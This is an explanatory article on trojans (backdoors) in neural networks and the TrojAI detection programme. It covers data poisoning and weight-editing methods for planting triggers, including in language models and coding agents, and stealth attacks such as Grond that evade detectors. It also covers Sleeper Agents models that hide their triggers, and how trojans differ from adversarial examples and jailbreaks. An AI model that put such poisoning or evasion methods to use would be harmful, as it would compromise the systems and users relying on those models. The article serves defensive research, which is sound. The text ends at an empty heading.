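# Detecting trojans in trained neural networks: the TrojAI programme, its methods and results, and how trojans differ from adversarial examples

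## What a trojan in a neural network is and how it gets there

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has built into a neural network. The network works normally until a chosen pattern, word or condition appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wanted. Researchers began publishing on trojans of this kind in 2017. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, announced a programme called TrojAI to find out whether software can detect a trojan by inspecting a finished model. Work began in 2020, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosting a public leaderboard. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes reducing the threat as feasible but not simple and lists the complete removal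 of a trojan among the unsolved problems.

### How a network is made and tested

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings. An image classifier, for instance, takes in a photograph as a list of numbers and puts out one probability for each class it knows; the class with the highest probability is its answer. In between lie layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a second set of numbers called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ. If a₀ is the input, layer i computes

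aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

and hands the result to the next layer. The weights w and biases b together are the network's parameters. A small classifier has many thousands of them and a large language model has billions.

Engineers normally set these values through training rather than by hand. They collect examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "stop sign" or "speed limit", and measure how far the network's answers are from the right ones. A training procedure then repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the error. Afterwards, the engineers test the network on held-out data, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. The network's accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right.

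Most buyers judge a network's quality by that figure alone. Nobody can tell what a network does by reading its millions of weights, so people test it on a sample of inputs. The test can reveal a fault only if the sample includes inputs that trigger it.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a small yellow square stuck to it. The yellow square is the trigger, and the answer "speed limit" is the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of photographs without the square that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered photographs that produce the target behaviour. An attacker builds a trojan into the network before delivery, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone alters after training to fool an untampered network.

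Some invented numbers show what a buyer is up against.

| Test | Honest network | Trojaned network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary photographs: correct answers (clean accuracy) | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| 200 stop signs with a yellow square: answer "speed limit" (ASR) | 1.0% | 97.0% |

The buyer runs only the test in the upper row. The two networks' results on it differ by three photographs in a thousand, a gap that could easily arise between two training runs with no trojan. Even if the test set happened to include a couple of stop signs with yellow stickers, they would lower the trojaned network's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and the errors would look like ordinary mistakes. The test in the lower row reveals the trojan immediately, but the buyer must already know the trigger to run it.

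### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built this classifier in *BadNets*, but started with an easier task, recognising the small greyscale images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. They added copies of some training images with a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner, gave the copies false labels, and trained on the mixture, a method called data poisoning. In one series of attacks, the single pixel was meant to make the network read one particular digit as another, and they tried all 90 combinations. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained only on clean data, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it.

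The researchers used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and triggers about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the trojaned network had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without a trojan, and it labelled 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, clean accuracy was 90.2%, and the network mislabelled 93.7% of the triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that the trigger can work outside edited images.

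The averages make the attack look slightly harder to notice than it was. On speed limit signs alone, accuracy on clean images fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the network was trained with the yellow square as its trigger, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. A buyer who checked accuracy class by class might have noticed the drop, but only by comparing the network with an honest one, which a buyer would not have.

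Gu and his co-authors then found groups of neurons (the individual units of a layer) that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These neurons were in the last of the layers that pick out visual features. People often reuse such layers through transfer learning. Instead of training from scratch, a user downloads a trained network, keeps its feature layers and retrains only the final ones for a new task. A trojan in the feature layers might therefore survive the retraining.

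To test whether a trojan survives retraining, Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a trojaned network on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly more than the 72.7% of a comparison network that had never contained a trojan. On triggered signs it scored 61.6%. The trigger alone explains little of this drop, since the comparison network lost only 2.5 points on the same signs. When the researchers amplified the trigger neurons before retraining, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the comparison network, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The trojan survived retraining, but it now lowered accuracy on triggered signs instead of specifically making the network read "stop" as "speed limit".

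The attacker in *BadNets* runs the training. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker needs neither control of the original training nor the original training data. They took a network someone else had trained, worked backwards through it to generate a trigger, reconstructed substitute training data from it, and retrained it on that data. In their face-recognition example, the retrained network identified stamped pictures of three different people as a fourth person. Because the trigger is computed from the network, the attacker can't choose it freely, as with the yellow square. But anyone who can download a model can trojan it and redistribute it.

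### What the buyer cannot see

Liu, Xie and Srivastava pointed out in *Neural Trojans* (2017) that larger networks take more effort to train, so it is often more practical to buy one from a vendor, but the buyer then knows nothing about how the vendor trained it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) argues that because large language models cost so much to train, many users share the same few models, and one compromised model can reach all of them. Such sharing was already visible on a smaller scale in 2018, when Liu and colleagues noted that Mozilla's speech-recognition model, DeepSpeech, had been downloaded more than 16,000 times in two months.

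*BadNets* describes a user who outsources the training of a network. The user specifies the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers, and the trainer returns the parameters. The user then measures accuracy on a private held-out set and accepts the network if the accuracy reaches some threshold a*. An attacker acting as the trainer wants the network to reach a* but also to change its answer whenever the trigger is present. The user's test measures only accuracy on the held-out set, so the attacker can pass it by delivering a network that performs its intended task well.

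A user who downloads a trained model has even less information to judge it by. In 2017 Gu and colleagues surveyed the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of trained image models, which had 39 models. Its listings could include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users could check that they had the right copy. Twenty-two of the linked pages gave no hash. On another page the hash did not match the file, and none of the page's 24 comments mentioned this, though the page had 49 stars. The researchers suspected an oversight, but tampering would have produced the same mismatch. They recommended digital signatures, which would help against a file swapped in transit but not against a dishonest publisher, because a signature proves only that the file is the one the publisher meant to send.

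Reese and colleagues explain that organisations get models from vendors, from open repositories or by adapting a larger model, and often have little or no view of the original training data. TrojAI therefore left the screening of datasets to others and concentrated on inspecting models after training. The concern has since spread from classifiers to AI agents, which run programs and change files on a user's behalf. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to hijack coding agents. Building a model in-house does not entirely remove the risk. An intruder who gets into a company's accounts, development pipeline or storage can alter the weights there, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

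### Ways in: architecture, weights and data

The easiest trojan to picture is a second, small network beside the main one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets its output override the main network's when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues described this design to explain why trojans are possible, but they could not use it because the user dictates the architecture in their scenario. Their main achievement was to get the same effect by changing only the weights of a network with the prescribed architecture. Someone who downloads the architecture and weights together does not have the protection of a fixed architecture. An attacker who has a finished model does not always need to retrain it either. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that involves no training. However, a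 careful person can find an added part by comparing the model's list of layers with the published design. TrojAI's final report includes such architecture backdoors among the ways of placing triggers in models.

A trojan can also be planted by changing a model's weights directly, which leaves the architecture as it was and can be done long after training has ended. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) lists this method beside data poisoning and credits it to work from 2018. In 2026, the edits became smaller and AI agents became able to make them. In November, Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, reported that their method, Lazarus, turns a capable AI agent into a trojaned one by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. The same month Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, had AI agents plant trojans in models that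 handle both images and text by editing less than 0.03% of the weights, with no training and hardly any loss of ordinary performance. Microsoft, where the Lazarus team works, has not seen attackers use that method, according to Pogorelec. Auditing the original training data can't rule out trojans planted in these ways, because that data can be clean.

Poisoning the training data is still the method that requires the least access. The attacker doesn't need to touch the model, or even know who will train it, as long as some of the attacker's examples end up in the training set. For years it was unclear how many examples this takes. In the digit experiments of 2017, the attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. An attacker could not supply 10% of the data for a language model that learns from a large part of the public web, and later researchers worked with much smaller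 shares, such as 0.1%. But they still thought in percentages, which was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more of it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) removed this reassurance. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. These were meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure.

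The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (the word fragments such models process), or 0.00016%. An attacker following the 0.1% rule would have prepared about 600 times as much poisoned text.

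The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in other settings. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the poison went into fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, and the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The evidence is limited, because the largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest in use, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a trojan could produce. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trojan, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

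*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which clean data strengthens a trojan, though it had seemed that clean data would either weaken one or make no difference. The main experiment relies on the fact that one language model can pass a habit to another with the same starting weights through unrelated text. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to prompts that included the name Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that did not.

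Longer training does not explain this. Repeating the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many training steps as the full mixture still produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced an effect of at most 4.0%. When the team kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and disappeared at the lowest and highest shares.

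Their explanation is about credit. In the poisoned examples the task (continue this list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so nothing in the data settles which of them goes with the German habit. Training takes the cheaper option and ties the habit to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the habit. That leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a small regression model, in which the share L of the habit that appears on triggered prompts is

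L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the pull that keeps the network near its original behaviour, expressed as a number of examples. The constant a applies to the task and c, which is much larger, to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples (q = 1) shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. The measured values were close, at 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the match is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. The formula also doesn't explain why a second language model learned the habit without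 any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples.

The effect occurs only when the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German disappeared. The effect also requires enough poisoned examples. In the German experiment, no amount of clean data helped when there were fewer than about 500 poisoned lists. In an image version of the test, adding clean data mainly extended an existing trojan to more digits. The team put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. Without clean data, the patch already made the model classify those digits as 7 almost every time. Adding 9,000 clean images of the same digits raised the patch's success rate on digits that had not been poisoned from 9.8% to 60.5%.

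Still, this is a problem for anyone who screens training data one batch at a time. A batch can pass every test, including a trial run of training a model on it, and yet produce a trojan when another team mixes it with clean data of the same kind and trains on the result.

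## How trojans differ from adversarial examples

A stop sign with a yellow square on it fools a trojaned classifier, and a stop sign overlaid with faint, carefully computed noise can fool a clean one. In both cases, someone has altered the input and the network misclassifies it. Researchers had worked on defences against computed noise for years before the first trojans appeared. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found only partial support for what they described as the general belief that these defences also stop trojans.

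### The two attacks in formulas

Write f(x; θ) for the answer that a network with parameters θ gives to an input x, and y for the right answer. Someone making an adversarial example takes θ as given and looks for a small change d to one input:

find d with ‖d‖ ≤ e such that f(x + d; θ) ≠ y

The bars stand for the size of the change, and e is the budget. Size is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. Under that measure, a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel's brightness may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

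A trojan attacker shapes the parameters as well. Let T be the operation that puts the trigger into an input, and t the target answer. The attacker wants a θ for which, on most inputs x,

f(x; θ) = y and f(T(x); θ) = t

For a sticker, T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where p is the pattern and the mask m is 1 on the pixels the sticker covers and 0 elsewhere. Other triggers mix a faint picture into the whole image, so T(x) = (1 − α)·x + α·p for some small α.

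*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that T must move the input only a short distance. It does not specify how to measure that distance, and the choice matters. A sticker covers few pixels but may change each of them completely, so the change is small if measured by the number of pixels altered, but about the largest possible if measured by the most that any one pixel changes.

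| | Adversarial example | Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| When the fault arises | In ordinary training; the attacker finds it afterwards | When the attacker poisons the data or alters the model |
| Who knows the input that works | Nobody, until someone searches for it | The attacker, from the start |
| Does it work on other models? | Often | Only on models with the same trojan |
| Must the change be small? | Yes, by definition | No, as long as the attacker can get it into the input |
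| Evidence in the weights | Nothing that an honest network lacks | Altered parameters, though they may be hard to recognise |

A control test by Abad and colleagues supports the third row. They added their triggers to images and ran the images through networks without a trojan. The networks gave the target answer at about the rate expected by chance, roughly 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred.

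The difference in the last row makes a programme like TrojAI possible. A trigger may be invisible, and an attacker may disguise its effect on the network's internal activity, but every trojan must alter the parameters, as Xu and Koffas (2025) point out in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They tested 12 attacks, many designed for stealth, against 17 defences, and found that defences working on the parameters easily weakened even the stealthy ones. They then built an attack, Grond, that spreads the trojan over many neurons to get past those defences as well. In principle, then, the parameters always contain evidence of a trojan, but an inspector may have nothing to compare them with.

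### An example with 101 features

Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 100 features, where each weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. One input scores 4, and "yes" is the correct answer. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.25 can lower the score most by moving every feature by 0.25 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5, to 1.5, so the classifier still answers "yes". The calculation covers the worst case, so it proves that the classifier is robust at this input to changes of up to 0.25 per feature.

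With a budget of 0.5 per feature, the same strategy lowers the score by 5, to −1. This is an ordinary adversarial example. Nobody has tampered with the classifier. It adds up many small changes, and its answer flips once the change per feature passes 0.4.

Now an attacker adds a feature, x₁₀₁, which is 0 in all clean data, and one extra unit:

new score = old score − 100 × max(0, x₁₀₁ − 0.9)

On clean data the unit contributes nothing, so clean accuracy stays the same. The robustness test also gives the same result, because a change of 0.25 raises x₁₀₁ only from 0 to 0.25. That doesn't activate the unit, so the lowest possible score is still 1.5. But if an attacker sets x₁₀₁ to 1 and leaves every other input alone, the unit subtracts 100 × 0.1 = 10 and the score drops to −6.

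The test result would be the same if the unit's weight were −1,000,000 instead of −100, because the test doesn't cover the region where the unit acts. A search that follows the slope of the score wouldn't detect the unit there either, since the unit's output is flat below 0.9. Such a search would more likely find the ordinary adversarial example, which is 0.4 away, than the trojan, which needs x₁₀₁ to rise by more than 0.94.

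Real networks behave similarly. Abad and colleagues attacked trojaned image classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the error, while staying within the budget. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the search fooled the networks easily, but the trojan's target was among the answers it reached least often. With one trigger, which slightly warps the image, only 1.03% of the attacks reached the target. A different search, which used knowledge of the trojan, reached it on every image. The researchers conclude that a lack of adversarial examples leading to a class is no evidence that the class isn't a trojan's target.

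Raising the budget does not help the test identify the trojaned classifier. That classifier fails at a budget of 0.95 on every feature, but the clean one already fails above 0.4. A test that lets the attacker set any one feature to any value between 0 and 1 does work, because the clean classifier's score can then fall by at most 0.1, while the trojaned classifier's score falls by 10. This test works because it happens to match the trigger. It would miss a unit that responded only when three features were high at once.

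An extra unit written in by hand may look contrived, but training on poisoned data can produce something similar. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a model with a linear score plus one non-linear unit:

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

Here u is the input direction the unit responds to, and β is the strength of its response. When training can adjust both to the data, as in modern networks, an attacker can succeed with a weaker trigger or fewer poisoned examples than when the features are frozen. The paper reports this effect on synthetic data and on three sets of real images.

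### Why robustness is no certificate against trojans

Adversarial training, the most common defence against adversarial examples, builds the attack into the training. Gao and colleagues write it as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of loss(f(x′; θ), yᵢ)

B(xᵢ) is the set of all inputs within the budget around training example xᵢ. The inner part finds the worst input in that set, and the outer part adjusts the parameters until even that input gets the label yᵢ. This protects inputs near each training example, but in the example above, inputs with x₁₀₁ = 1 lie outside all of these sets.

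Adversarial training also assumes that every label is correct. If an attacker has added a stop sign with a trigger, labelled "speed limit", to the data, adversarial training trains the network to answer "speed limit" for that picture and for slightly altered versions of it. An attacker who runs the training, as in *BadNets*, can also train for robustness and plant a trojan in the same run. NIST did this for TrojAI's third round, training models adversarially and putting trojans in half of them. The models still classified more than 99% of ordinary images correctly.

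Certified robustness replaces the search for a bad input with a proof that none exists within the budget, as in the calculation with 2.5 above. The proof is sound, but it covers only inputs within that budget. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that a certificate against trojans has to allow for changes to the training data and the live input at once. It derives joint guarantees for two training methods, one that limits the influence of any single example and one that combines the votes of models trained on separate portions of the data, and tests them on small images. Such a guarantee depends on how the model was trained, so it is useful to a company that trains its own model on data it doesn't trust, but not to a buyer assessing a finished model that someone else trained.

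Filters for adversarial inputs check the inputs to a running system and reject any that look manipulated. In *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) considered using these filters against triggers, at a time when nobody knew whether defences against adversarial examples and defences against trojans had anything in common. Even an effective filter tests only the inputs, so if it flags nothing for a year, the model may be clean or nobody may have used the trigger yet.

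### What adversarial training does to a trojan

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making a network robust to adversarial examples can make a trojan easier to plant. They trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. They kept the poison deliberately weak by placing a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, using only images from the target class and leaving their correct labels unchanged. With no false labels to learn from, the ordinary networks often failed to learn the trojan.

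| Images | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

Training for certified robustness had the same effect, raising the trojan's success rate on the digits from 36.3% to 92.4%. A single altered pixel worked on 31.1% of the CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training.

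Weng and colleagues explain this by the features each network relies on. An ordinary network relies partly on fine patterns that predict the class well but that people can't see. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network relies on larger, sturdier features instead, such as a sticker that always accompanies one class. The explanation fits stickers better than it fits another of their triggers, which removed the blue from a small patch. A robust network should not favour such a subtle feature, yet the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 33.5% to 72.4%. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred a narrower claim than a general trade-off, namely that robust networks rely on different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers that come with correct labels.

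A year later, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reported nearly the opposite. Its trojan succeeded every time with ordinary training, at each level of poisoning, but at most 5% of the time with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network also made more errors on its training data as the share of poisoned data grew, which could serve as a warning to whoever runs the training.

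Gao and colleagues resolved part of the conflict by varying the kind and size of the changes used in training. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard sticker, again with correct labels, and trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. Raising the limit as far as 12/255 made the trojan stronger, as Weng and colleagues had found, and its success rate reached 100%. At 16/255 the success rate fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy had by then dropped to about 70%. Training against images with slightly shifted pixels worked far better, cutting the sticker's success rate to 3.0% while keeping clean accuracy at 84.2%. The same method did poorly against a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, but limiting the change to each pixel to just 4/255 cut that trojan's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%.

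The 101-feature example applies here too, with training taking the place of the test. The network learns to keep the right answer when the trigger appears if the changes used in training resemble the trigger, but not otherwise. The resemblance need not be exact, since training with changes limited to 16/255 stopped a sticker trigger, even though changes that small are far too faint to draw a sticker.

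A defender who doesn't know the trigger can combine several kinds of image change. Gao and colleagues combined pixel limits with shifts, which held the average success rate of seven trojans on CIFAR-10 to 2.4% but lowered average clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell by about 20 points. Few developers would accept that loss of accuracy as a precaution, and a buyer can't rely on a dishonest developer to do so.

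Later work has not revived the hope that adversarial robustness would also protect against trojans. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies for the observation that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to trojans. For language models, Reese and colleagues point to *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models that behave well until a trigger appears. In that study, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the bad behaviour remained but was harder to find.

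### Where each defence looks

Much of the confusion clears up once each defence is set beside the thing it examines.

| What the defence examines | Examples | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | The whole training set | Trojans planted by editing the weights |
| The finished model | Trigger inversion (such as Neural Cleanse), weight analysis | The parameters, often with some clean inputs or reference models | Triggers unlike those the method expects |
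| Live inputs | STRIP, filters for adversarial inputs | A place in the running system | A trojan that nobody has triggered yet |
| The surroundings of clean inputs | Adversarial training, certified robustness | Control of the training, or a budget to test | Triggers outside the budget |

Xu and Koffas tested 17 defences. Five check a finished model, three check inputs, and nine try to repair the model. Fifteen need some clean data, and only one works without access to the network's internals.

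Filtering the training data assumes that a poisoned example gets its label for a different reason from other examples with that label. A stop sign with a yellow square as its trigger and a real speed limit sign may both be labelled "speed limit", the first because of the square and the second because of its number. To use spectral signatures, the defender first trains a temporary network on all the data, including the poisoned examples. For every example with a given label, the defender records how strongly the neurons in one layer respond, condenses these numbers into a short signature, and discards the examples whose signatures are furthest from the average. Activation clustering starts from the same numbers but sorts the examples into two groups and discards the group that looks suspicious. With either method, the defender then trains the real network on the remaining data.

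Weng and colleagues tested both methods by measuring the share of discarded examples that were poisoned. For stickers with false labels and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned, the share was 81.6% for spectral signatures and 100% for clustering. For stickers with correct labels and adversarial training, it was 50.1% for spectral signatures and 48.2% for clustering.

Those last two figures are about what random removal would achieve. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, and all the poison was in one of them, so 5% of the whole set is half of that class. Discarding images from the class at random would therefore hit poison 50% of the time. With 1% of the data poisoned, random removal would score 10%, and the two methods scored 10.6% and 9.6%. The filters had stopped working, even though the researchers had told the first one which class to search and had picked the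 right group for the second. However, the comparison changes both the labels and the training, so it doesn't show how much of the failure is due to adversarial training.

Weng and colleagues also found that one defence, Neural Cleanse, worked better on robust networks. It reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model, then trains the model to ignore it. With this defence, an attack using a complex watermark on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 39.3% in the ordinary network and 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. The labels also differed between the two cases, but it makes sense that the reconstructed trigger would be more recognisable in a network that relies on large, visible features.

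### Jailbreaks

People who work with language models are more likely to confuse trojans with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. Reese and colleagues write that even experts mix up defences against trojans, adversarial attacks and jailbreaks. They distinguish the two by how widely each one works. The same jailbreaks tend to work on different models, presumably because the models had similar training text and safety training, whereas a trojan is specific to the model that carries it. A defender can therefore test a new model with a collection of known jailbreaks, but no such collection exists for triggers. However, inserting a trojan means deliberately modifying the model, which leaves clues that a targeted defence can use.

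Trojaned models can share the same triggers and behaviours, contrary to the final report's claim that no two do. An attacker who poisons a public dataset plants the same trigger in every model that learns from it, and Souly and colleagues planted one gibberish trojan in models of very different sizes. But a trigger does nothing special in a model that never learned it. This suggests a simple check, which is trying a suspicious phrase on unrelated models of similar ability. If it works on all of them, it is probably a jailbreak rather than a trojan trigger.

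Trojans and adversarial examples can be impossible to tell apart by their effects alone. Reese and colleagues review one attack that corrupts the human ratings developers use to make a model safe, so that the model complies with any harmful request when given a certain phrase. A user who comes across the phrase would see it as a jailbreak, although the attacker planted it as a trigger.

### Where the line blurs

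So far an adversarial example has been a change computed for one input. It is also possible to compute a single change d that works on most inputs:

f(x + d; θ) ≠ y for most x

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change d that makes a model misclassify most inputs. If it also pushes those inputs towards one class t, then f(x + d; θ) = t for most x, which is the second half of the definition of a trojan with the trigger function T(x) = x + d. The only remaining difference is that nobody set the weights θ to produce this response, and an inspector can't observe that in a finished model. Reese and colleagues concede that "behaviorally, the two are very similar." If a detector finds a patch that a model responds to strongly, it may have found a planted trigger or a weakness that nobody planted, called a natural trojan.

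An attacker can also deliberately erase the difference by using an adversarial perturbation as the trigger. In the Grond attack, the attacker computes a faint universal adversarial perturbation and then trains the network to respond to it. Xu and Koffas report that the attack withstood all five methods they tried for detecting trojaned models.

Abad and colleagues argue that planting a trojan creates a region inside the network that many patterns besides the original trigger can reach. They averaged one layer's activity over clean images and over triggered ones, and took the difference as the trojan's direction. Moving a clean image's activity 0.6 of the full distance in that direction raised the average probability of the target answer from about 7% to about 90%. They then searched for adversarial examples by making small changes to each image that both produced the target answer and pushed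 the activity in the same direction. With changes limited to 32/255, this succeeded on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images for all four kinds of trojan they tested.

If the researchers are right, detection is easier than it seemed, because an inspector needs to find only one of many patterns that work. But the success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers computed a separate change for each image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and such attacks can also steer clean networks to a chosen class. They report no such attack on their clean networks for comparison, so their case depends on the shared direction. They say the strongest evidence would be a single pattern that works across many images and models, which has not yet been found.

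*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also argues that adversarial examples and triggered images have an underlying connection, and uses it to erase trojans. Weng and colleagues cite work by another group that plants a trojan in its own network as a honeypot. Adversarial attacks on that network converge on the planted weakness and produce inputs that are easy to recognise.

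NIST could not remove the overlap between trojans and adversarial examples, but it tried to reduce it. If the models in a test resist adversarial examples, a strong response to some patch is more likely to indicate a trojan. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, told participants on 29 October 2020 that the programme was moving straight to its third round because of concerns about false positives in the second. The new models followed the old design with adversarial training added, partly to show how such training affects detection. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the training used perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, with attacks on 10% or 30% of the batches. Some models were trained with PGD, and others with a method that needs less computation, from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), *Fast is better than free*.

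Fast methods of this kind train the network against a single-step attack, and it may suddenly become very good at resisting that attack but lose all resistance to others. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The final network classified 76.6% of the single-step attack images correctly and none of those made with ten steps of PGD.

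They trace the collapse to the attack noise. The noise computed for images of one class comes to contain a common pattern, and the network learns to identify the class from that pattern instead of from the picture. The patterns then act much like triggers, one per class, though nobody poisoned the data. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a term based on the average pattern to the training, and the network classified 34.0% of the ten-step images correctly. Zhao and colleagues did not examine NIST's models, whose training included attacks in only a minority of batches, so it is unknown whether any "clean" model in the third round learned such patterns.

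Reese and colleagues found that adversarial training settings shifted detection accuracy by no more than 2% in two later rounds. They analysed 70 detectors from the object-detection round of August 2022 and 96 from the image-classification round that September. They included only detectors that already performed well, so the analysis can't show whether adversarial training helped or hindered weaker ones.

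## How TrojAI builds and scores its tests

TrojAI's evaluators built 27 datasets between 2020 and 2024, including the rounds of August and September 2022. Their basic method hardly changed. They trained a set of models, planted trojans in about half, and measured how well other people's software identified the trojaned ones.

### Who did what, and when

IARPA presented the programme to potential research teams on 26 February 2019 and invited proposals that May. At first the only goal was detection. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to mitigation because, Reese and colleagues explain, throwing away an expensive model is often impractical even after a trojan is found in it. The last round dates from December 2024. The research teams finished that month, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*,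 and the final report is dated 23 January 2026.

IARPA's official programme page, *TrojAI*, lists four lead research organisations: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. They wrote the detectors with university groups, including those at Purdue, Indiana and Stony Brook. Four other organisations handled testing: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. NIST generated the models and ran the test server. The Applied Physics Laboratory was already a partner when *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described the project. It later joined NIST and the Software Engineering Institute in experiments on when the submitted detectors work and fail.

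### One round from start to finish

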